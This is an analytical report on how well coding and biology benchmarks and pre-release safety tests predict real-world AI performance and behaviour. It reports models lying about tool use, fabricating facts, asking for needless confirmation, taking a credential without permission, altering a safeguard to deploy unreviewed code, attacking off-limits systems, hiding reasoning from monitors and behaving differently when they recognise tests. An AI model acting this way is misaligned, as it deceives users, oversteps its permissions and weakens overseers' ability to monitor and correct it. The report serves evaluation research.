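An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found that code could pass the tests and still not be ready to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These problems were about as common among attempts that had failed the tests, so the score did little to predict them.

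A model can do well on each requirement of a job and still usually fail the whole job. If it meets each of five independent requirements 80% of the time, it meets all five only 33% of the time. Uneven abilities make this worse, because one weak area can spoil most attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at some simpler ones.

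Code that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that the four attempts that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, compared with the 1.3 hours people had averaged on the original tasks. In both studies, the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

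### Did the tests rank the five models correctly?

The maintainers' reviews also provide rare evidence on how models rank, since they cover several models on the same tasks. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
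|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The tests and the maintainers' reviews rank six of the ten pairs of models in the same order and three in the opposite order, with one tie, so Kendall's tau is 0.3. An unrelated test would match the reviews at least this well 24% to 41% of the time, depending on how the tie is broken. The same model came first in both rankings, but GPT-5 came second on the tests and joint last in the reviews.

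GPT-5 was the only model in the study not made by Anthropic, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. This resembles the earlier case of CLIP, except that GPT-5, the unusual model here, did worse than its score suggested. But one model is not enough to show that benchmarks generally misjudge models from a different developer. The three best models passed the tests on almost the same number of problems, so their order could easily have changed with a different sample.

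The time horizons are also uncertain. Most of the benchmark's problems take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extrapolate to shorter or longer tasks. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate time horizons, but not that its data show how quickly the maintainers' figures are improving.

Test scores were also an imperfect guide to progress between models, overstating one improvement and barely showing the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its work. Many of its attempts had improved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on just three more problems than Opus 4, although its code quality improved.

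Over the whole period, adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1. The evidence that the gap is widening is therefore weak. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study can't show how well the tests rank current models.

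### Faulty problems and memorised answers

A benchmark can also mismeasure the part of the job it tests. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because models were increasingly likely to have seen its problems during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to Useful Machines, a website that summarised the results, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, including tests that rejected working code.

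That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have had little room left to distinguish between strong models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark with 731 public problems in four programming languages. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken too. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the model to use the original programmer's names for parts of the program, even though the model wasn't given those names.

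According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from past changes to the software projects used in the test.

Faulty problems lower every model's score but don't necessarily change the ranking. If 82 of 500 problems can't be solved, the better model will still tend to solve more of the other 418. Memorised answers are more likely to change the ranking, because some models may have memorised more of them than others. Suppose model A solves 80% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 67% overall. Model B solves 75% of the sound problems but has memorised answers to 30 of the faulty ones, so it scores 69% and ranks first.

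Repairing the tests would not by itself close the gap that METR found, because the gap comes from code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject. METR also checked for the opposite error by asking maintainers to review changes that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid changes on only one of 27 problems, and correcting for this error rate barely affected the results. OpenAI found many more faults, but it examined problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, where faults are likely to be concentrated. METR's sample was small and not random.

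### Experienced developers with and without AI

In a randomised trial, AI made experienced programmers slower, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

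Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut it by 20%. People's own estimates of how much AI helps are therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

A simple model shows how a benchmark score of about 50% can be compatible with a slowdown. Suppose a developer would take *h* minutes to do a task alone. Trying AI first costs *c* minutes for writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and the developer otherwise has to start again, the expected time is

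$$T=c+(1-p)h$$

With *h* = 60, *c* = 25 and *p* = 0.5, the task takes 55 minutes on average, 8% less than without AI. If only half of the AI's apparent successes are good enough to use, *p* falls to 0.25 and the average rises to 70 minutes, 17% more than without AI. The benefit depends on *p*, *c* and *h*, but the benchmark measures only *p* and may overestimate it.

In the trial, *h* was probably low because the developers knew their projects well. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on tasks they were more familiar with. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI did not use much of what the developers knew about them. The researchers warned that AI could still help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar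 code.

That result is now out of date because it describes tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

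Benchmark scores rose between the two trials, so they would predict a change in this direction. But METR regards the new estimates as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

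The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that he avoided submitting important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work on new code, where he thought AI might have helped more.

How much the missing tasks matter depends on how much AI would have helped with them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% in the second experiment and calculates that it could be 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

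### A company that doubled its output

A study of one software company found larger gains, but it counted pull requests rather than measuring useful work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers used two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, with no spending limit.

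The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Part of this rise may not have been due to AI, so He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow as they used it more.

That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

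A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the number, as Goodhart's law predicts. Developers could have done this by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also rose when individuals adopted AI, not when the company announced the target. This suggests that developers were producing more code, although nobody measured what the extra code was worth.

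The extra code doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company could merge twice as much code partly because people checked less of it.

When a tool speeds up one stage of a job, the other stages limit the total gain. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

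$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time between an idea and a finished product. A model that triples coding speed makes the whole process 1.25 times as fast, while one that makes coding six times as fast makes the whole process 1.33 times as fast. The better model still ranks first, but most of its advantage disappears, so a field trial would need to be much larger than a coding test to detect the difference.

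The model assumes that faster coding leaves the other stages unchanged, which may be too optimistic. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros AI's software. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. A study by He and colleagues found no such decline in quality, because the company they studied did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes. But that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fix in other ways. Faros sells software for monitoring developers, and its data don't show that AI caused the problems.

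At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The same models can therefore be much more useful in one part of a company than in another, and a single benchmark score can't show where. The results of METR's first trial, which used large, old projects, fit this pattern.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

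In a randomized trial, AI models that scored well on biology benchmarks did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

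The researchers chose the models based on the models' scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of questions about cloning (copying and assembling DNA). Leading models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. Yet four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. Both predicted rates were clearly too high, but the ratio falls just inside the interval,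 so the trial could not rule it out.

Intermediate results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Counting only finished projects can leave out this kind of help, and benchmark scores can fail to reflect what people need to finish a project.

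Perhaps novices didn't know how to get good answers from the models or recognise bad ones. Experts write the questions for many benchmarks in technical language that a beginner might not use. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though cell culture involves judging the health of cells by eye. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging greater use might not have helped.

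Benchmarks may also leave out the physical skills the work requires. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see how the tasks were done. The models also made mistakes with the written part of the work. In the cloning task, they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, although the researchers had chosen these models partly for their performance on cloning questions.

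A separate study provides some evidence that novices can use AI well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed tasks on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On many of the benchmarks, novices with AI did about as well as the AI alone, or better.

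Novices could therefore get useful answers from AI when the whole task was on a computer. The smaller benefit in the laboratory may have come from the physical work, the length of the project or differences between the two studies. A trial that gave the same novices both kinds of task and the same models could help separate these explanations. AI also did not help with every computer-based task. On a set of long-form virology questions, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

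Newer models could produce a different result in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of what someone determined to cause harm could do with the most capable systems.

### Why field trials rarely compare models

Measuring whether AI helps at all is expensive, and the difference between two good models is usually smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it. In METR's first trial, 246 tasks gave an estimate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 3,400 similar tasks. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would be about $1 million.

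Researchers also struggle to keep the model fixed. Participants in the biology trial could switch between models, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last few weeks. Becker and colleagues let developers choose their own AI tools. This freedom makes a trial more realistic, but the result then reflects a mixture of models with different benchmark scores.

Comparing results before and after a new model's release does not reliably show how much the model helped. The company that He and colleagues studied gained access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in turn. Reviewers had regarded the two Opus models as major advances, partly because of their benchmark scores. But developers were also using AI more each month, and the researchers had no record of which model they used. When the researchers tested an imaginary release in August 2025, it appeared to raise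 output as much as the real ones. They concluded that they could not separate the effects of different models.

A much cheaper method than a field trial is to give several models the same tasks and have professionals judge the finished work, as METR did with the four maintainers. This avoids the differences between users that make field trials so noisy, but it can't show which model would save a person the most time, because no user is involved. A model that writes slightly worse code but explains it clearly could rank lower with reviewers and still be more useful to the developer who has to repair it.

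## Do safety tests predict how a new model behaves once deployed?

Safety tests can predict many of the large changes in a new chat model's behaviour if developers run them on realistic conversations. But the best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the forecasts from those tests were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Tests that used deliberately difficult prompts predicted behaviour less accurately. For agents, two tests of the same model have given opposite impressions of how safe it is.

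A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capability or behaviour before its release. Safety evaluations are meant to predict how often the model will misbehave in real use, for example by assisting with self-harm or claiming to have done work it hasn't done. Developers can measure this more easily than whether AI saves people time, because they can sample real conversations after release and have another model grade them. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between models' pre-release test results and their real-world performance.

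### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that the company calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
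3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, label every reply. The share of replies that it flags for each misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models misbehaved. This is an efficient way to collect examples of rare problems, but it can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of ordinary prompts, but mostly on different ones. The new model will pass most of the prompts that the old model failed, although it is no safer.

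Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The first set of old conversations came from GPT-5, so the forecasts cover the other three releases. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the results.

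They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or harassment, and deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

### Good at large changes, poor at small ones

When a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of the same 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These cases cover only the nine kinds of forbidden content for which both tests exist. Across all 20 misbehaviours, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

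Challenging Prompts got some of these cases wrong because its extremism prompts were too easy. None of the models failed any of them, so the test predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted each prediction as an error. In the other ten cases, the simulations were right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times.

Neither method reliably predicted the direction of smaller changes. The simulations were right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. For example, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on Challenging Prompts for eight of the nine misbehaviours, but in real use four of those eight became more common and four less common.

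In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 15 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 10 or 22.5 per 100,000.

In the figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the forecast rates of misbehaviour have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. GPT-5.2's old rates, used without any simulation, have a correlation of about 0.87 with them, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The forecasts' correlation is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and largely stay that way from one model to the next.

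The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
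| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often, but the actual rate rose by a fifth. A developer who trusted both forecasts would have wrongly stopped worrying about fabrication.

To test whether the simulation beat an assumption of no change, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises forecasts for making the observed result improbable. For rare events, the simulation's penalty minus the penalty for assuming no change is approximately

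$$(p-b)-q\ln\frac{p}{b}$$

where *p* is the forecast, *b* is the old model's rate and *q* is the new model's real rate. A negative value favours the simulation. With rates per 100,000, lying about tools gives about −97, fabricating facts gives +100 and calculator hacking gives +57. The other 17 misbehaviours almost cancel out, so the simulation does slightly worse overall, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. This score gives most weight to large errors about common misbehaviours, and a different outcome on just one or two of them could have reversed the result.

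The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because nobody knows before a release which misbehaviours will change, and picking them out afterwards removes the cases in which the no-change forecast was right.

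OpenAI's forecasts from before the release of GPT-5.4 were also less successful than its later ones. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

Both sets did better on average than Challenging Prompts, though only the first could have helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model. If neither method were really better, a difference as large as the first set's would arise by chance about 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the second. The researchers then found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the 0.6% to 4.7%.

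### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, although the researchers already knew what to look for. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers simulated that release afterwards, their automated search found the behaviour, so they concluded that the method would have caught it in advance. That is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common misbehaviour.

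The researchers traced such errors by also having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. If the simulation were perfect, this rerun would produce the same rates as real use. The forecast's error is then the product of two others:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{rerun}}\times\frac{\text{rerun}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first factor reflects differences between the conversations people had with the old and new models. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the real product. Suppose the real rate is 30, the rerun gives 10 and the forecast is 15. The simulation understates the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of three, but using older conversations raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate and makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

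The largest errors in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

The small effect of using older conversations is encouraging for the method, but the four models were closely related and people probably used them in similar ways. A model with new abilities might attract different requests, and replaying old conversations would not show how it handled those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

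OpenAI also tried the method with much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so old conversations can be useful, at least for chat. Outsiders can also use WildChat to try the method, which matters because OpenAI supplied the models, the private data and the graders for its own study.

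The study also does not establish whether the grader's labels are correct. The researchers used the same grader before and after release, so a close match shows that the simulation predicted those labels. If the grader misses some form of deception, both rates will be too low and may still agree.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes a test of whether a monitor for coding agents can catch misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. Researchers removed each known category of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the level at which people usually review a case. It could therefore have detected a new kind of misbehaviour without rating it severe enough for human review.

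### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. They also used monitors to search that reasoning for any discussion of how people might grade or oversee the model.

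| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. The detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

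The detector's near-perfect record shows that a model can recognise traditional tests when asked, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model considers whether it is being tested while taking the test, or that it changes its behaviour as a result. For example, the detector recognised SWE-bench transcripts almost every time, but the researchers found no case in that or any other capability test where the model stated that it was in an alignment test. In alignment tests, the monitors more often judged that awareness of being tested had affected the model's decisions, but reading a model's reasoning can't prove what caused its behaviour.

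If awareness does change behaviour, it can distort both the level and the ranking. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which a model thinks it is in a test. The misbehaviour rate in the test is then

$$m=a\,q_{\text{aware}}+(1-a)\,q_{\text{unaware}}$$

where the two *q* terms are the model's misbehaviour rates when it is and isn't aware. Suppose that when unaware, model A misbehaves in 4% of cases and model B in 2%, and that neither misbehaves when aware. If A recognises 75% of the test cases and B recognises 25%, the test gives rates of 1% for A and 1.5% for B. A looks safer, although in real use, where models rarely suspect a test, it would misbehave twice as often.

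A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly during a test because it mistakenly believes that nothing in its environment is real.

A correction for test awareness measured on one model may not fit the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo had only three days to test it and concluded that, with so much test awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

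### A good result in chat, a worse one in agent tasks

Safety tests based on chat can miss ways in which a new model behaves worse as an agent. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulated conversations to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would produce about as much forbidden content in ChatGPT as GPT-5.5 did. In separate tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including taking actions nobody had asked for, although this was still rare.

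For the chat forecast, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel. It found two notable changes. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold, at which one comparison in ten would appear significant by chance, and did not adjust for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be noise.

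Comparing simulations of two models doesn't remove errors that affect the models differently. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 showed an apparent increase in fabricated facts, but the company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

The simulation had improved by the GPT-5.6 release. Rerunning GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates within a median factor of 1.2 of the real ones. But OpenAI had changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. The 1.2 figure is therefore evidence that the simulation closely resembled real use, but it doesn't show that the simulation had correctly forecast a new model's behavior.

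### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change over time. A developer can't test an unreleased model on the real systems, since the test might cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

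The researchers checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a language model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to judge which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that simulated the tool responses the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. With these additions, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

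OpenAI used a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flagged actions included taking a password-like token from a running service without permission and changing a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, 42 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 66 times.

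The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, but part of it could come from a change in what was visible to the monitor. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information there. If so, Astra could be flagged less often without behaving better. This is less likely to explain the difference in the most serious cases, because in OpenAI's other tests, highly destructive actions were usually recognisable without the reasoning.

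Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the models in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, although the remaining tasks could include some in which a model was aware but didn't express it.

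The simulation seems to have been somewhat less realistic for Astra. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier study, although OpenAI used a newer judge. But the model reasoned about grading or oversight at almost the same rate in simulated and real tasks. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because customers use its agents differently than employees do.

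Simulations can be useful even if they don't accurately predict rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company, uses them to catch faults in customer-service agents, such as failed calls to software tools. The company can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and fix the problems it finds. It still decides whether to deploy based on results with real customers.

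### Two tests that disagreed about Astra

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack computer systems outside its assigned task. It gave models very difficult hacking problems and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI created this test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation.

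The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result in a similar situation. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's test was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in a slightly different one. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested only two off-limits targets, both in unusually difficult hacking problems, so the absence of attacks is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other tasks.

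Neither result measures how often Astra would do this in real use. In AISI's test, the model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was right that the environment was simulated, the danger in real use would be smaller. AISI had not established how much this affected Astra's actions. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

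### What can a clean red-team result prove?

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such tests support some claims about safety and not others, and that testers can often calculate which. To support a claim about real use, a test needs enough cases to detect a difference that matters, and those cases must represent real use. Good performance must also extend beyond the test's prompts.

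Deployment simulation does well on the second requirement because it uses ordinary conversations, but rare problems may never appear in them. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red-teaming can find such problems by searching for them directly, but its success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter them. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement.

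Kaur's calculation starts with two possibilities, that a model is dangerous or that it is acceptably safe. Suppose a red-team campaign produces harm from a dangerous model with probability *q*₁ and from a safe one with probability *q*₀. If *n* independent campaigns all fail to produce harm, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. This would lower a 50% chance of danger to 10%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead, the same failure would lower the chance only to 40%. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore doesn't make a red-team test informative unless the test succeeds much less often against safe ones.

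The difficulty with a new kind of model is knowing *q*₁ and *q*₀. Testers may have learned from older models which attacks work, and a new model can resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to get past its earlier models. On high-risk biology prompts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly because the prompts were designed to defeat models like it, so the gap exaggerates how much safer Astra is.

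To guard against this problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt to its answers. This evidence makes it more likely that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *q*₁. To measure *q*₁, OpenAI would need a dangerous model of the same new kind.

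## When does a new system need its tests re-validated?

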